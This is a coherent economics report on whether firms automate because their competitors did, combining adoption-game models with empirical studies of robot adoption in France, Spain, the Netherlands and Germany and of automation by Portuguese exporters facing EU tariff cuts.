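# Do Firms Automate Because Their Competitors Did? Evidence from Robots, Trading, Enterprise Software and AI

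## What forced adoption means and how it could be detected

Automation means handing people's work to machines or software. Firms in one industry often automate within a few years of each other. A common explanation is competitive pressure, in which a firm loses customers to rivals that have automated until it automates too, even if its owners, managers or workers would rather have kept the old way of working for the sake of jobs or safety. This is hard to establish because we can see what a firm did after its rivals automated, but not what it would have done if they hadn't. A preference that the firm overrode also leaves little trace, so reluctant and eager adopters look alike in most data. Evidence comes from industrial robots, exporters under tariff cuts, firms that want to protect jobs, high-frequency trading and its risk checks, enterprise software, experiments on firms, a model of excessive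 automation, AI agents in ordinary companies, and the developers of the strongest AI models.

### The definition and the decision rule

Adopting a technology means putting it to use. Adoption is forced when a firm would not adopt if its rivals did not, does adopt when they do, and ends up worse off than if no firm had adopted. This definition excludes firms that would have adopted anyway, firms that lose business to automated rivals but never adopt, and firms that follow their rivals into something that leaves them all better off, such as a common technical standard.

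Let *s* be the share of a firm's rivals that have adopted. Write π₁(*s*) for the firm's profit with the technology, before paying for it, and π₀(*s*) for its profit without. The firm adopts if

π₁(*s*) − π₀(*s*) > *p* + *c*

where *p* is the price of the technology and *c* is the preference cost: what adopting costs the firm's decision-makers beyond money, such as lost jobs or added danger that they care about. It has a money value, namely the profit they would give up to avoid those things.

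Rivals' adoption usually lowers π₀ because adopters cut prices and take customers, which economists call business stealing. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* analyses two firms facing a cost-cutting innovation, where the first to adopt can expect to profit at the other's expense. The other firm's incentive to follow depends on the gap between its profits with and without adoption, so a fall in π₀ alone is not a reason to adopt. Rivals' adoption can move that gap either way. Adoption decisions are strategic complements if the gap widens as more rivals adopt, and strategic substitutes if it narrows.

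Adoption decisions are substitutes in many standard models of price and quantity competition, because a machine that saves a fixed sum on every unit is worth less to a firm that has already lost half its sales to rivals that adopted. Adoption decisions are complements when customers leave a non-adopter much faster than an adopter loses them, for instance because customers have come to expect a speed or a price that only the technology makes possible. Forced adoption requires complements, unless the preference cost itself shrinks as rivals adopt. With substitutes and a fixed preference cost, a firm that wouldn't adopt when its rivals hadn't would have even less reason to adopt once they had.

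### A worked example

Suppose the technology costs 12 and the owner would give up 8 in profit to avoid the resulting layoffs. The two add up to 20. If no rival adopts, the firm earns 100 without the technology and 115 with it. If all rivals adopt, it earns 60 without the technology and 85 with it. The table shows an adopter's profit minus this 20, for these numbers and two variations.

| Profits, without / with the technology | No rival adopts: stay out | No rival adopts: adopt | All rivals adopt: stay out | All rivals adopt: adopt |
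|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 115 alone, 60 / 85 after rivals | 100 | 95 | 60 | 65 |
| 100 / 130 alone, 60 / 85 after rivals | 100 | 110 | 60 | 65 |
| 100 / 130 alone, 70 / 80 after rivals | 100 | 110 | 70 | 60 |

With the original numbers, a lone adopter gains 15, which is less than 20, so it doesn't adopt. A firm whose rivals have all adopted gains 25 by adopting, so it does. "Nobody adopts" (100 each) and "everybody adopts" (65 each) are therefore both stable, meaning no firm can do better by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance game, in which each firm would hold back if it were sure the others would too. If the industry ends up at 65, every firm is a case of forced adoption.

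If profits change evenly between the two extremes, the tipping point is half, so a firm adopts if it expects more than half of its rivals to adopt and stays out if it expects fewer. An owner who is indifferent to layoffs compares a gain of 15 with a price of 12 and adopts even if no rival does. If such owners run more than half of the firms, the rest will adopt against their own wishes. The reluctant firms' accounts will then understate the damage, because they show a profit of 73 and leave out the 8 for the owner's dislike of layoffs.

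If the 115 is raised to 130, adopting alone yields 110, which beats 100, and adopting after everybody else has yields 65, which beats 60. The only stable outcome is that every firm adopts, although all of them would prefer that none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, not forced adoption in the strict sense, because each firm would have adopted even if its rivals had not. Its rivals' adoption makes the firm poorer but does not change its decision, so a manager who says "we had no choice because the others were doing it" is mistaken about the reason.

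Suppose a firm earns 100 if no firm adopts and 130 if it alone adopts. If all its rivals have adopted, it earns 80 by staying out and 70 by following, so it stays out and shrinks. If all firms are alike and profits change evenly as more of them adopt, about three-quarters adopt and every firm earns 85. A researcher who measured only the non-adopters' losses would report heavy competitive pressure. That pressure is real, but it discourages adoption.

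### When a promise to hold back can last

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general form of this problem, starting from ice hockey players who skated without helmets. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that if the league required helmets everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Schelling plotted the payoff from each of two choices against the number of other people making one of them. If one choice has the higher payoff whatever the others do, everyone makes it, and a better outcome needs coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice depend on everybody else's. If each choice has the higher payoff when most others make it, there are two stable outcomes, and it may be enough for people to confidently expect one another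 to choose the better one.

To see why, suppose every firm promises not to adopt. With the payoffs above, a firm in the assurance game that believes its rivals gets 100 for keeping its promise and 95 for breaking it, so it keeps it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same firm would get 110 for breaking its promise, so it adopts. Its gain from doing so is larger when every other firm keeps the promise (10) than when none does (5).

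Schelling also asked how large a group must be for its members to gain by holding back while everyone else does as they please. In both games, the group must include a little over an eighth of the firms for a non-adopter to earn more than the 65 it would get if all adopted. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, each member would still do better by leaving, however large the group. In the assurance game, members no longer gain by leaving once the group passes half the industry, and the remaining firms then want to join. Heal and Kunreuther studied choices that reinforce each other in this way and showed that a population stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes can tip into the better one.

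Two recent models of AI and employment disagree about whether firms can sustain restraint in automating without enforcement. Both start from the observation that workers who lose their jobs spend less, so one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), each firm profits from automating whatever the others do. Talk does not help, no voluntary agreement is self-enforcing, and the remedy is a tax on automation. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) instead treats human teams as a fixed cost, which is worthwhile when demand is high, and AI as a cost per use, which is better when demand is low. Two stable outcomes are then possible, one in which firms keep their teams and one in which they automate. Every firm earns more when all keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone in an automated market would lose money.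 The remedy can be a transfer from automated firms to those with teams, which drops to zero once the teams are back. The models reach different conclusions because of a modest difference in their assumptions about costs, which is a reason to look at particular industries before trusting either one.

### Whether scruples survive competition

The example kept the preference cost at 8 whatever the rivals did. The economist Andrei Shleifer, whom First Things quoted in *Does Economic Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior* (2011), argued that owners buy ethical behaviour much as they buy other goods, and buy less of it when their income falls. Rivals who cut costs by dubious means push down prices, the scrupulous owner gets poorer, and his scruples weaken. On this account *c* falls as *s* rises, and a firm could follow its rivals even though the profit gap had not widened at all. (Shleifer thought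 that competition would raise standards in the long run, by making societies richer.)

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim. Fiercer competition makes a firm lose more sales when it behaves ethically, but it also squeezes margins, so each lost sale matters less. They prove that the two effects cancel exactly if prices are flexible, the cost of behaving better is proportional to output, and sellers weigh the harm they do in proportion to the quantity they sell. An owner who minds dismissing a particular team of forty people may not meet the last condition. The effects also fail to cancel when prices cannot adjust, or when a highly ethical firm is close to breaking even and ends up imitating its less ethical rivals. Automated rivals tend to push a non-adopter towards breaking even, so this exception may matter more for automation than the general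 result. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, go further and argue that competition tends to drive the most ethical suppliers out of the market altogether.

### Other reasons why rivals adopt together

Firms may automate in response to a shared shock, such as machines getting cheaper or labour getting more expensive for everyone at once. If the price in the example falls from 12 to 5, price plus preference cost is 13, which is less than the lone adopter's gain of 15, so every firm automates without regard to its rivals. In the industry's statistics, this looks the same as a cascade.

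Firms may also learn from each other. No firm knows in advance how well a new technology will work, but each has some information of its own, and a competitor's purchase suggests that the competitor's information was encouraging. A firm in this learning channel adopts because of its rivals but expects to gain, whereas a firm in the competition channel adopts to avoid losing customers.

Another reason to adopt is mimetic pressure, or imitation for its own sake. When the benefits are uncertain, copying others looks legitimate or safe. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divided the many theories of business imitation into two groups. In one, firms follow others who seem better informed, and in the other, they copy to keep level with rivals. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* found support for both among Japanese soft-drink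 makers, who copy each other's new products far more than American soft-drink makers do. Competition does not always make firms alike. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, in *Competition or Imitation?*, point out that sociologists who stress imitation expect organisations to become more alike, while those who stress competition expect them to diverge as rivals exclude one another from the same niche.

Selection is the easiest explanation to overlook. An industry can automate without any firm changing its mind if non-adopters shrink or close while adopters grow or enter. This happened to a large extent in American steel. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) follows American steel plants from 1963 to 2002, as minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, competed with integrated mills, which make steel from iron ore. No plant switched from one technology to the other,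 but the minimills' share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002. Between 1982 and 1992, most of the plants that opened were minimills and most of those that closed were integrated mills. Integrated mills held on longest in sheet steel, where minimills were slow to match their quality. A researcher with only industry totals would have concluded that steelmakers adopted the new process, when in fact one set of plants replaced another.

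### What evidence separates them

Fairly simple data can separate some of these explanations. Records that follow individual firms over time reveal selection, because they show whether the old firms changed or just disappeared. Researchers can distinguish learning from competition by looking at whose adoption a firm responds to, since a firm can learn from a similar company that serves quite different customers but cannot lose business to it. A monopolist can learn too, so a response that is just as strong where competition is weak suggests learning. The shared shock is harder to rule out, and economists have three main ways of dealing with it.

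A difference-in-differences comparison compares how firms affected by an event changed with how unaffected firms changed over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, shocks common to both cancel out and the remaining difference is the effect of the event. Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano (2024), in *Technology Spillovers, Diffusion and Rivalry in Firm Networks*, used a version in which the events occur at different dates for different firms. Firms with business links to an adopter became more productive and more likely to adopt, while adoption by competitors was associated with negative effects in the short run. Business stealing would produce those negative effects, but a firm that loses business to an adopter has not necessarily adopted the technology itself.

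An instrument is something that changes rivals' adoption and affects the firm's own choice only through that change. The researcher uses only the part of rivals' adoption that the instrument predicts. *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (Lin, 2023) applied this method to electronic medical records in American hospitals, using links between hospitals of the same chain in different markets, and found that adoption decisions are complements. But Lin also found that choosing the locally dominant vendor could raise a hospital's profits, so the result may mean that hospitals gain from one another's adoption, which is the opposite of being forced to adopt.

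*Robots, Employment and Wages* (2026) measures the effects of robots on jobs in Turkey, using robot adoption in eight European countries as an instrument for adoption in the same Turkish industries. This removes shocks specific to Turkey, but the instrument would not isolate pressure from rivals, because robots become cheaper for the firm as well as its competitors.

A randomised experiment assigns a treatment by chance, so any later systematic difference between the treated and untreated groups is the treatment's effect. Researchers cannot order a random half of an industry to automate, but *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) randomised what firms knew about their rivals. It used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms to tell half of them how many firms of similar size in the same sector used AI or robots, then asked all of them about their expectations and plans.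 The random assignment also serves as an instrument, because dividing the shift in plans by the shift in expectations gives a firm's response to each extra percentage point of adoption it expects among rivals. This design rules out shared shocks as an explanation, but it does not by itself separate fear of rivals from learning. It also measures only intentions unless researchers return later to see what the firms bought.

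Nobody has observed the same industry without the technology, so estimates of whether firms ended up worse off than if nobody had adopted rely on models, or on places where a rule kept the technology out. Evidence that firms would have preferred that nobody adopt is also scarce. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) gives an example of such a preference from hockey, where players who skated without helmets almost always voted in secret ballots for a rule requiring them. The business equivalent is a company that automates while supporting a binding limit on every firm, including itself, or that gave up profit to avoid automating before its rivals. Support for a limit deserves some suspicion, because a firm that is behind its rivals has its own reasons to want one, and public statements deserve more suspicion still. After a Boston player was hit in the head with a stick, his teammate Don Awrey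 announced that he would start wearing a helmet and did not care what anybody said, but Schelling noted that anyone watching the games on television knew he was still playing without one.

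## Industrial robots in France, Spain and the Netherlands

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble. Customs, tax and survey records show which firms have them, so economists can track what happens to a firm when its competitors buy robots. In France, Spain and the Netherlands, such firms lost sales and staff, which is consistent with business stealing. There is much less evidence of forced adoption, in which these losses lead firms to buy robots they would otherwise have done without. Few firms bought robots, and those that did were mostly large and already growing.

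### A measure of competitors' adoption

*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), a study of the Netherlands, measures the competition a firm faces from robots as robot users' share of its industry's sales, excluding the firm's own sales. Suppose an industry sells 100. Firm A has robots and sells 30, firm B has none and sells 20, and small firms without robots sell the other 50. B's rivals sell 80 between them, and 30 of that comes from a robot user, so B's score is 37.5 percent. A's rivals have no robots, so A's score is zero. If the measure included a firm's own sales, A would raise its own score by buying robots, and its later growth would look like an effect of competition.

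Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, had finer data for France, where tax files break down a firm's sales by industry. For each firm, they added up the market shares of its competitors that had robots in each industry, then averaged these totals, weighting each industry by its share of the firm's sales. Suppose B makes 60 percent of its sales in the industry above, where A holds 30 percent of the market, and 40 percent in another industry, where robot users hold 10 percent. B's score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 percent. A small firm C, which sells only in the first industry, scores 30 percent.

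The French estimates compare firms like B and C, which have the same main industry but face different amounts of competition from firms that use robots. A boom or slump in the main industry affects both, so it cancels out.

### Gains for adopters and losses for their rivals

The French sample consists of manufacturing firms active from 2010 to 2015. Acemoglu and colleagues identified the robot buyers from a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. Only about 1 percent of the firms bought robots, but they employed a fifth of the workers.

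*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers, which asked every four years whether they had robots. Because better firms are more likely to buy robots, the study gave more weight to adopters and non-adopters that were similar beforehand. In the Dutch data, a firm counts as an adopter if it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots since 2009.

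| | France, 2010–2015 | Spain, 1990–2016 | Netherlands, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 55,390 | 4,446 that began without robots | 46,914 |
| Firms that adopted | 598 (1%) | 644 (15%) | 218 (0.5%) |
| Output or value added at adopters, relative to other firms | +20% | +20 to 25% | +15% |
| Jobs or hours at adopters, relative to other firms | +11% | +10% | +4% |
| Jobs or hours at a firm, for each 10 points more adoption by rivals | −2.5% | −2% | about −5.5% |

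The last row converts the three results to a common scale. In the French example, C's score is 8 points higher than B's, so C should end up with about 2 percent fewer hours of work. Koch and colleagues found that non-adopters lose 10 percent of their jobs, and rather more of their output, when robot users' share of the industry's sales rises from zero to half. The Dutch estimate is that hours fall by 6 percent and value added by 4.4 percent when competitors' adoption rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. The standard deviation is about 11 points among workers whose employers had no robots, and the table assumes it is the same among firms.

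French firms that adopted robots probably took customers partly by charging less. Exporters that bought robots cut their export prices by 1 to 6 percent relative to others in their industry, though the 1 percent estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A firm's robot purchase and its competitor's losses could have a common cause. If a carmaker moves a contract from B to A, B shrinks, and A may buy a robot to handle the extra work. To address this in the Dutch data, Acemoglu and colleagues used the growth of robots in the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier as an instrument. A Dutch firm's lost contract cannot have caused that growth, and firms in those two countries do not compete directly with Dutch ones. Competitors' losses still appeared with this instrument, which makes the Dutch evidence on business stealing the most persuasive of the three.

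Rivals' robot adoption also affected wages at Dutch firms without robots. A rise of one standard deviation in competitors' adoption raised hourly pay by about 3 percent for workers whose jobs robots cannot easily do, presumably because the robot users were hiring more of them. Pay for blue-collar workers in routine jobs fell relative to that of their colleagues at the same firm. This relative fall makes buying a robot less attractive to a non-adopter than it was before its rivals bought theirs, because the workers a robot would replace are now relatively cheaper.

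### Closures among non-adopters

If firms without robots went out of business, estimates based on the survivors would understate the penalty for not adopting. The French sample cannot show whether this happened, because it includes only firms that stayed active throughout. The Spanish survey distinguishes firms that closed from firms that stopped answering. In their introduction, Koch and colleagues describe exit rates among non-adopters as significantly higher where robots spread, but in the results they call the evidence weak, which is the safer description to rely on. Among almost 100 surviving Spanish firms that answered the survey from 1990 to 2016, those that never used robots cut their workforces by more than 20 percent on average between 1998 and 2016, while those that had adopted robots by 1998 grew theirs by more than 50 percent.

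### Effects on whole industries

In France, the rivals' losses outweighed the adopters' gains. Adopters' hours rose by 3.5 percent when firms are weighted by size, less than in the table because large adopters grew less than small ones. Adopters employed 20 percent of the workers, so their growth added 0.7 percent to manufacturing employment. Losses at rivals subtracted 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent. Other reasonable calculations give falls of 1.2 to 4.1 percent. All of these estimates leave out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods may have created elsewhere in the economy.

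Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found a different total effect on employment in the United States. They compared manufacturing plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with non-adopters in the same industry and labour market. Employment rose by about 15 percent at the adopters and fell at the non-adopters, and the two changes roughly cancelled out within each industry. An earlier version, *The Effects of Robots on the Workplace*, found employment gains only at the plants with robots, but the 2025 version also reports gains at other plants of the same firm. This matters for the total because those plants are among the non-adopters.

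The French and American studies therefore disagree about whether robots reduce employment in an industry, but both find that firms without robots lose business to firms with them. Only the second point puts pressure on an owner to buy robots.

Robot adoption puts pressure on firms that share customers with the adopter. *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country* finds that in Indonesia between 2008 and 2015, plants without robots gained jobs when plants further down the supply chain used them. A parts maker gets more orders when the factory it supplies automates and expands, but loses orders when another parts maker does.

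### Whether adopters were better off than if nobody had adopted

Comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot show whether adoption was forced, because it leaves out what the adopters would have earned if nobody had bought robots. In the earlier example, this comparison would show a gain of 25 from following rivals, but it would not show that every firm earned more before anyone adopted.

The French estimates allow a rough check because they separate the effect of a firm's own robots from the effect of its rivals' robots. In the size-weighted estimates, adopting robots raises a firm's value added by 7.8 percent, and each 10-percentage-point increase in adoption by rivals lowers it by 2.1 percent. If rivals with robots hold a fifth of the market, an adopter's value added is still about 4 percent higher than if no firm had robots. The two effects cancel when rivals with robots hold about 37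 percent of the market.

On these numbers, the typical French adopter gained from the spread of robots and was not forced to adopt them. The check is crude because it uses value added instead of profit, leaves out the price of the robots, and relies on an estimate of how rivals' adoption affects value added that is so imprecise the effect could be zero. But in an industry where robot users hold most of the market, as may be true for some car-parts makers, adoption could plausibly have spread far enough to leave every firm with robots worse off.

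### Growth before the purchase

Adopters may also have been growing for reasons that had nothing to do with robots. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, examined this with French customs data for 1994 to 2013, covering 57,110 manufacturing firms, of which 859 imported robots. In a plain comparison, robot importers have about 10 percent more employment after they adopt. But sales and employment at future adopters were already growing faster than at other firms in the five years before they bought their first robot. Afterwards, their lead in employment gradually disappeared, while their sales changed little relative to other firms.

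Their explanation is that a rise in demand leads a firm both to hire and to automate, so robots and jobs go up together even if robots reduce jobs. To isolate the effect of automation, they needed a measure of how likely each firm was to automate for reasons unrelated to demand. They multiplied the share of a firm's jobs that robots could do at the start of the period, based on job titles such as welder or painter, by how heavily the other firms in its industry already used robots. The product is high only if a firm has workers whom robots could replace and belongs to an industry where robots work well.

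Employment fell at firms that had many replaceable jobs and were in industries with high robot use. Moving from an industry at the lower quartile of robot use to one at the upper quartile reduced employment by 0.36 percentage points a year more at a firm where 52 percent of jobs were replaceable than at one where 20 percent were. Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate that robots cut employment at adopters by 2.8 percent a year relative to non-adopters.

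Some of the job losses that the method attributes to a firm's own robots may be due to business stealing by automated rivals. Excluding every firm that had ever imported a robot left the estimated job losses unchanged. The remaining firms may have bought robots from French dealers, which customs records miss, and the rise in their value added per worker supports this. But losing work to automated rivals would also have reduced their employment.

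The timing of the purchases is better evidence of whether adoption was forced than the job losses are. A firm that automates because its rivals are taking its customers should be struggling when it buys, but the typical French buyer had been growing faster than other firms for years.

### Which firms bought robots

Firm size is the best predictor of robot adoption. Of the 21 French firms with more than 5,000 workers, 12 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. So did 15 percent of firms with 250 to 5,000 workers, 2 percent of those with 10 to 250, and 0.1 percent of the 34,280 smallest. In Spain, about 60 percent of firms with more than 200 employees used robots by 2014, compared with almost 20 percent of smaller firms.

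Spanish firms that adopted robots were larger and more productive before they bought them. A firm whose output was one standard deviation higher when it joined the survey was 7 percentage points more likely to adopt later, and exporters were 3 to 5 points more likely to adopt than similar firms that sold only at home. Firms with more university graduates were less likely to adopt, probably because their work was harder to automate. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) found a similar pattern in Germany, where robot use was rare and highly concentrated, and larger plants and exporters were more likely to adopt.

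Large firms adopt robots first because they gain more from them. A robot costs about the same to install however much the factory makes, but it saves money on every unit. This also suggests that rivals' robots should discourage a firm from adopting, as in the standard models of competition.

### Whether rivals' robots made robots worth buying

The model that Bonfiglioli and colleagues use makes the discouragement explicit. A firm chooses what share κ of its tasks to automate, and the most profitable choice satisfies

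1/(1 − κ) = [(1 − 1/σ) × (R/h) × ln(*w*/*r*)]^ρ

where *R* is the firm's sales, *h* is the price of the engineers and managers who set up the automation, and *w* and *r* are the costs of a worker and a machine. The number σ measures how readily customers respond to prices, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily machines can replace the firm's workers. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a firm plans to automate 20 percent of its tasks. If rivals' robots take a tenth of its sales, the right-hand side falls by about 5 percent, and the firm now automates only about 16 percent. Adoption decisions in this model are strategic substitutes, which leaves little room for forced adoption.

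The Spanish estimates seem to contradict this. Koch and colleagues let the effect of an industry's robot use differ between firms with and without robots. If a firm without robots produces 100 in an industry where nobody has them, their simplest estimates imply that it would produce 98 with robots, which is not statistically different from 100. If robot users make half of the industry's sales, the firm would produce 89 without robots and 111 with them. The effect of robots on the firm's output rises from roughly zero to 22, which is the pattern of strategic complements.

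There are at least two reasons to doubt that rivalry explains the result. First, robots spread furthest in the industries where they are most useful. By 2014, 55 percent of Spanish vehicle makers had them, against 3 percent of leather and footwear firms, and a robot would raise output more at a vehicle maker even if it had no competitors. Second, the Spanish measure of an industry's robot use includes the firm's own sales, so when a large adopter grows, the measure rises even if its rivals have not changed. The result also concerns output, whereas the decision to adopt depends on profit after paying for the machines. Adoption decisions may still be strategic complements, but the result is weak evidence that they are.

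The three main studies were not designed to test directly whether a firm was more likely to buy robots after its rivals did. Koch and colleagues explained which firms adopt robots by comparing firms in the same industry that joined the survey in the same year, which removes the influence of rivals along with everything else the industry shares. The Dutch estimates of competition cover only firms that did not adopt robots, so they exclude any firm that followed its rivals.

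The closest thing to a direct test is a secondary result in the French import study by Bonfiglioli and colleagues. They found that firms with replaceable jobs, in industries whose other firms already used robots, were more likely to start importing robots later. Between the same two kinds of firm compared in their employment estimate, the difference is about 0.7 percentage points over the period, which is large given that only 1.5 percent of firms imported robots at all. They interpret other firms' robot use as a sign that robots suit the industry, and do not discuss rivalry. Fear of losing customers or learning from competitors' experience could produce the same result. Better evidence on how firms respond to their rivals comes from Portuguese exporters whose foreign competitors became tougher, and from the Bank of Italy's survey experiment.

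### Jobs, scruples and brakes

None of these researchers had data on what owners or managers wanted, so the studies cannot show whether any of them adopted robots reluctantly. The studies do offer evidence on how much reason an owner who cares about jobs would have to object to robots. In Spain, adopters added jobs for low-skilled as well as skilled workers, and Koch and colleagues found no robust link between adoption and mass dismissals. On those estimates, an owner who refused robots to protect the workforce would have ended up employing fewer people. If Bonfiglioli and colleagues are right that robots destroy jobs at the firms that buy them, such an owner has more reason to be reluctant.

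Such an owner may not care about total employment, since the gains and losses fall on different people. At Dutch adopters, hourly pay fell by about 5 percent for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3.5 percent for everyone else. Among the same individuals followed over time, the fall was only 1 percent and the rise 1.5 percent. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, which may be why Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether existing workers kept their jobs.

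Strong employment protection might slow adoption, because a firm that cannot dismiss workers saves less by replacing them. Koch and colleagues tested this indirectly and found that firms with a larger share of workers on temporary contracts, who are easier to dismiss, were no more likely to buy robots. The test is weak because it compares firms within an industry and cannot detect the effect of a law or collective agreement that covers all of them.

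Of the 644 Spanish firms that adopted robots, 177 later gave them up, and another 70 started and stopped more than once. Smaller firms were somewhat more likely to quit. Over the 27 years of the survey, 85 percent of the Spanish firms that began without robots never reported using one, although their competitors' robots were costing them sales.

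## Portuguese exporters facing tougher competition

Non-adopters in France and Spain lost sales to firms with robots, but the studies did not show whether those losses led any of them to buy robots. Testing this requires a rise in competition that hits some firms harder than others for reasons unrelated to their own plans. *Robotizing to Compete* (Bastos, Flach and Keller, 2023) uses the European Union's removal of tariffs on goods from Central and Eastern Europe in the 1990s, which exposed Portuguese exporters to new competitors in their main market. On average, the exporters that faced more of this competition automated less. The exceptions were highly productive firms in industries where automation was already common. Keller's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Automation* (2024), reports the work in detail.

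### The tariff cuts

The EU signed association agreements with Hungary and Poland in 1991 and with six more countries by 1995, and removed its tariffs on their industrial goods in stages. The average tariff fell from 6.5 percent in 1993 to zero in 2001, mostly before 1998. Some of the tariffs removed had been as high as 35 percent. Central and Eastern European firms supplied 1.5 percent of the EU's manufactured imports in 1993 and 9 percent in 2004, while Portugal's share fell from 3 to 2 percent.

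Portuguese manufacturers sold more than 80 percent of their exports in this market. Their government negotiated delays in opening Portugal to the new competitors but could not protect Portuguese firms elsewhere in the EU. Portuguese firms also gained few customers from the new trade. In 2004, only about 2 percent of Portugal's manufacturing exports went to Central and Eastern Europe, compared with more than 12 percent for the rest of the EU.

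The EU's tariffs dated from before Portugal joined in 1986, and Keller found no substantial relation between the tariff on a product and Portugal's success in exporting it. If the EU had instead set high tariffs to protect products that Portuguese firms made badly, the tariff cuts would be a poor test, because the exposed firms would have been weak to begin with and might have automated little anyway. Exports of the more exposed firms also grew in line with those of other firms from 1988 to 1992, and a lasting gap opened from 1995.

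### Measuring exposure and automation

A firm's exposure depended on what it sold to the EU before the cuts. For each product, Keller took exports to the EU as a share of the firm's total sales in 1992, multiplied that share by the fall in that product's tariff, and added up the results. Suppose firm A sells 100 in total, including exports to the EU of 40 in a product whose tariff falls by 12 points and 20 in a product whose tariff falls by 3. Its exposure is 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 points. Firm B also sells 100 in total and exports 60 to the EU, but all of its exports are in the second product, so its exposure is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points.

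Firms that export a lot to the EU may differ from other firms, so the main estimates hold the total share exported there constant. They therefore compare firms like A and B, which depend equally on the EU and differ only in their products. The strictest estimates also compare only firms of similar size in the same industry.

Keller measured automation using customs records of imported industrial robots and numerically controlled machine tools, such as lathes and drills run by a program rather than by hand. Portugal had few makers of such equipment in the 1990s, so most of it came from abroad. Firms spent far more on the machine tools than on the robots. Of the roughly 4,000 exporters in the sample, 5.2 percent imported some of this equipment between 1992 and 1998.

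As in France, import records miss firms that buy through a local dealer. In *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that most Hungarian firms with robots got them through integrators, companies that supply robots and set them up. These adopters were smaller than the firms that imported robots directly. If small Portuguese exporters also used integrators, some of the firms that Keller counts as non-adopters had automated.

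### What the exposed firms did

The table shows how firms changed between 1992 and 1998 for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The percentages are approximate.

| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed firms |
|---|---|
| Total sales | −20% |
| Exports to the EU | −13% |
| Number of products exported to the EU | −24% |
| Prices of exports to the EU | −3% |
| Employment | −7% |
| Total hours worked | −9% |
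| Hourly pay | no clear change |
| Automation imports per production worker | −23% |
| Chance of importing any automation equipment | −3 percentage points |

Exposed firms narrowed their product range and cut prices in the EU but not in other export markets, as one would expect if the new competitors were the cause. Keller concludes that only sales to the EU fell, but the estimates for domestic sales and for exports outside the EU are also negative, at about 10 percent each, and are too imprecise to show whether those sales fell.

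The exposed firms also saved on labour by hiring fewer people, especially low-skilled workers, and by shortening the hours of existing staff. They bought fewer machines that replace workers, even though such machines can cut a firm's wage bill.

The estimated 23 percent fall in automation imports comes from comparing firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Before Keller controlled for industry and region, the estimate was 57 percent, evidently because many of the exposed firms were in industries or regions where automation was rare. Controlling for industry and region but not size gave 25 percent. Firms might also have bought machines early because they saw the tariff cuts coming. Controlling for their purchases in 1988 to 1991 reduced the estimate to 18 percent, which is still statistically significant.

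The exact percentage should be read with some caution because most firms imported no automation equipment, and an increase from zero has no percentage size. To keep these firms in the calculation, Keller used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead of the logarithm, but with so many zeros the results depend partly on the units of measurement. The fall in the chance of importing any equipment does not have this problem, and at three percentage points it is large relative to the average of 5.2 percent.

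### The most productive firms

Keller also found that, across all industries, the response depended little on a firm's initial productivity, measured by sales per worker. A firm at the 90th percentile, which sold about €62,000 more per worker than one at the 10th, reduced its automation almost as much.

The results differ in industries where automation was relatively common, meaning at least 7 percent of exporters had imported the equipment. In these industries, the basic effect of exposure was a 52 percent fall in automation imports, but moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of productivity added about 140 percentage points, enough to turn the fall into a rise. The same move changed the effect on the chance of importing any equipment from a decrease of 6 percentage points to an increase of about 9.

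It is hard to say how many firms automated more. Keller assumes that the response changes linearly with productivity, which implies that a difference of about €23,000 in sales per worker is enough to cancel the fall in automation. That is little more than a third of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the firms that automated more may not have been just a few of the most productive. Sales per worker is also an imperfect measure of competitiveness because it is high at firms that already own many machines, so the result may partly reflect experienced adopters buying more.

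### Why competition can discourage automation

As with the French and Spanish robots, the cost of these machines is largely fixed, so a firm has less reason to buy one when its sales are shrinking. Competition can still encourage a firm to buy one if the machine would help it win back customers.

Suppose a firm sells 100 units at a profit of 3 each, and a machine would raise the profit per unit to 5. The machine is worth 200 to the firm. Then new competitors take a fifth of its orders. If the firm is so far behind that it would lose those orders even with the machine, the machine is worth only 80 × 2 = 160. A stronger firm could win the orders back because the machine would lower its costs. It would earn 80 × 3 = 240 without the machine and 100 × 5 = 500 with it, so the machine is worth 260.

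If the machine costs 180, both firms would have bought it before the competitors arrived, but only the stronger one buys it afterwards. If it costs 220, neither would have bought it before, but the stronger firm now buys it. That firm ends up with 280, more than the 240 it would earn without the machine but less than the 300 it earned before the competitors came.

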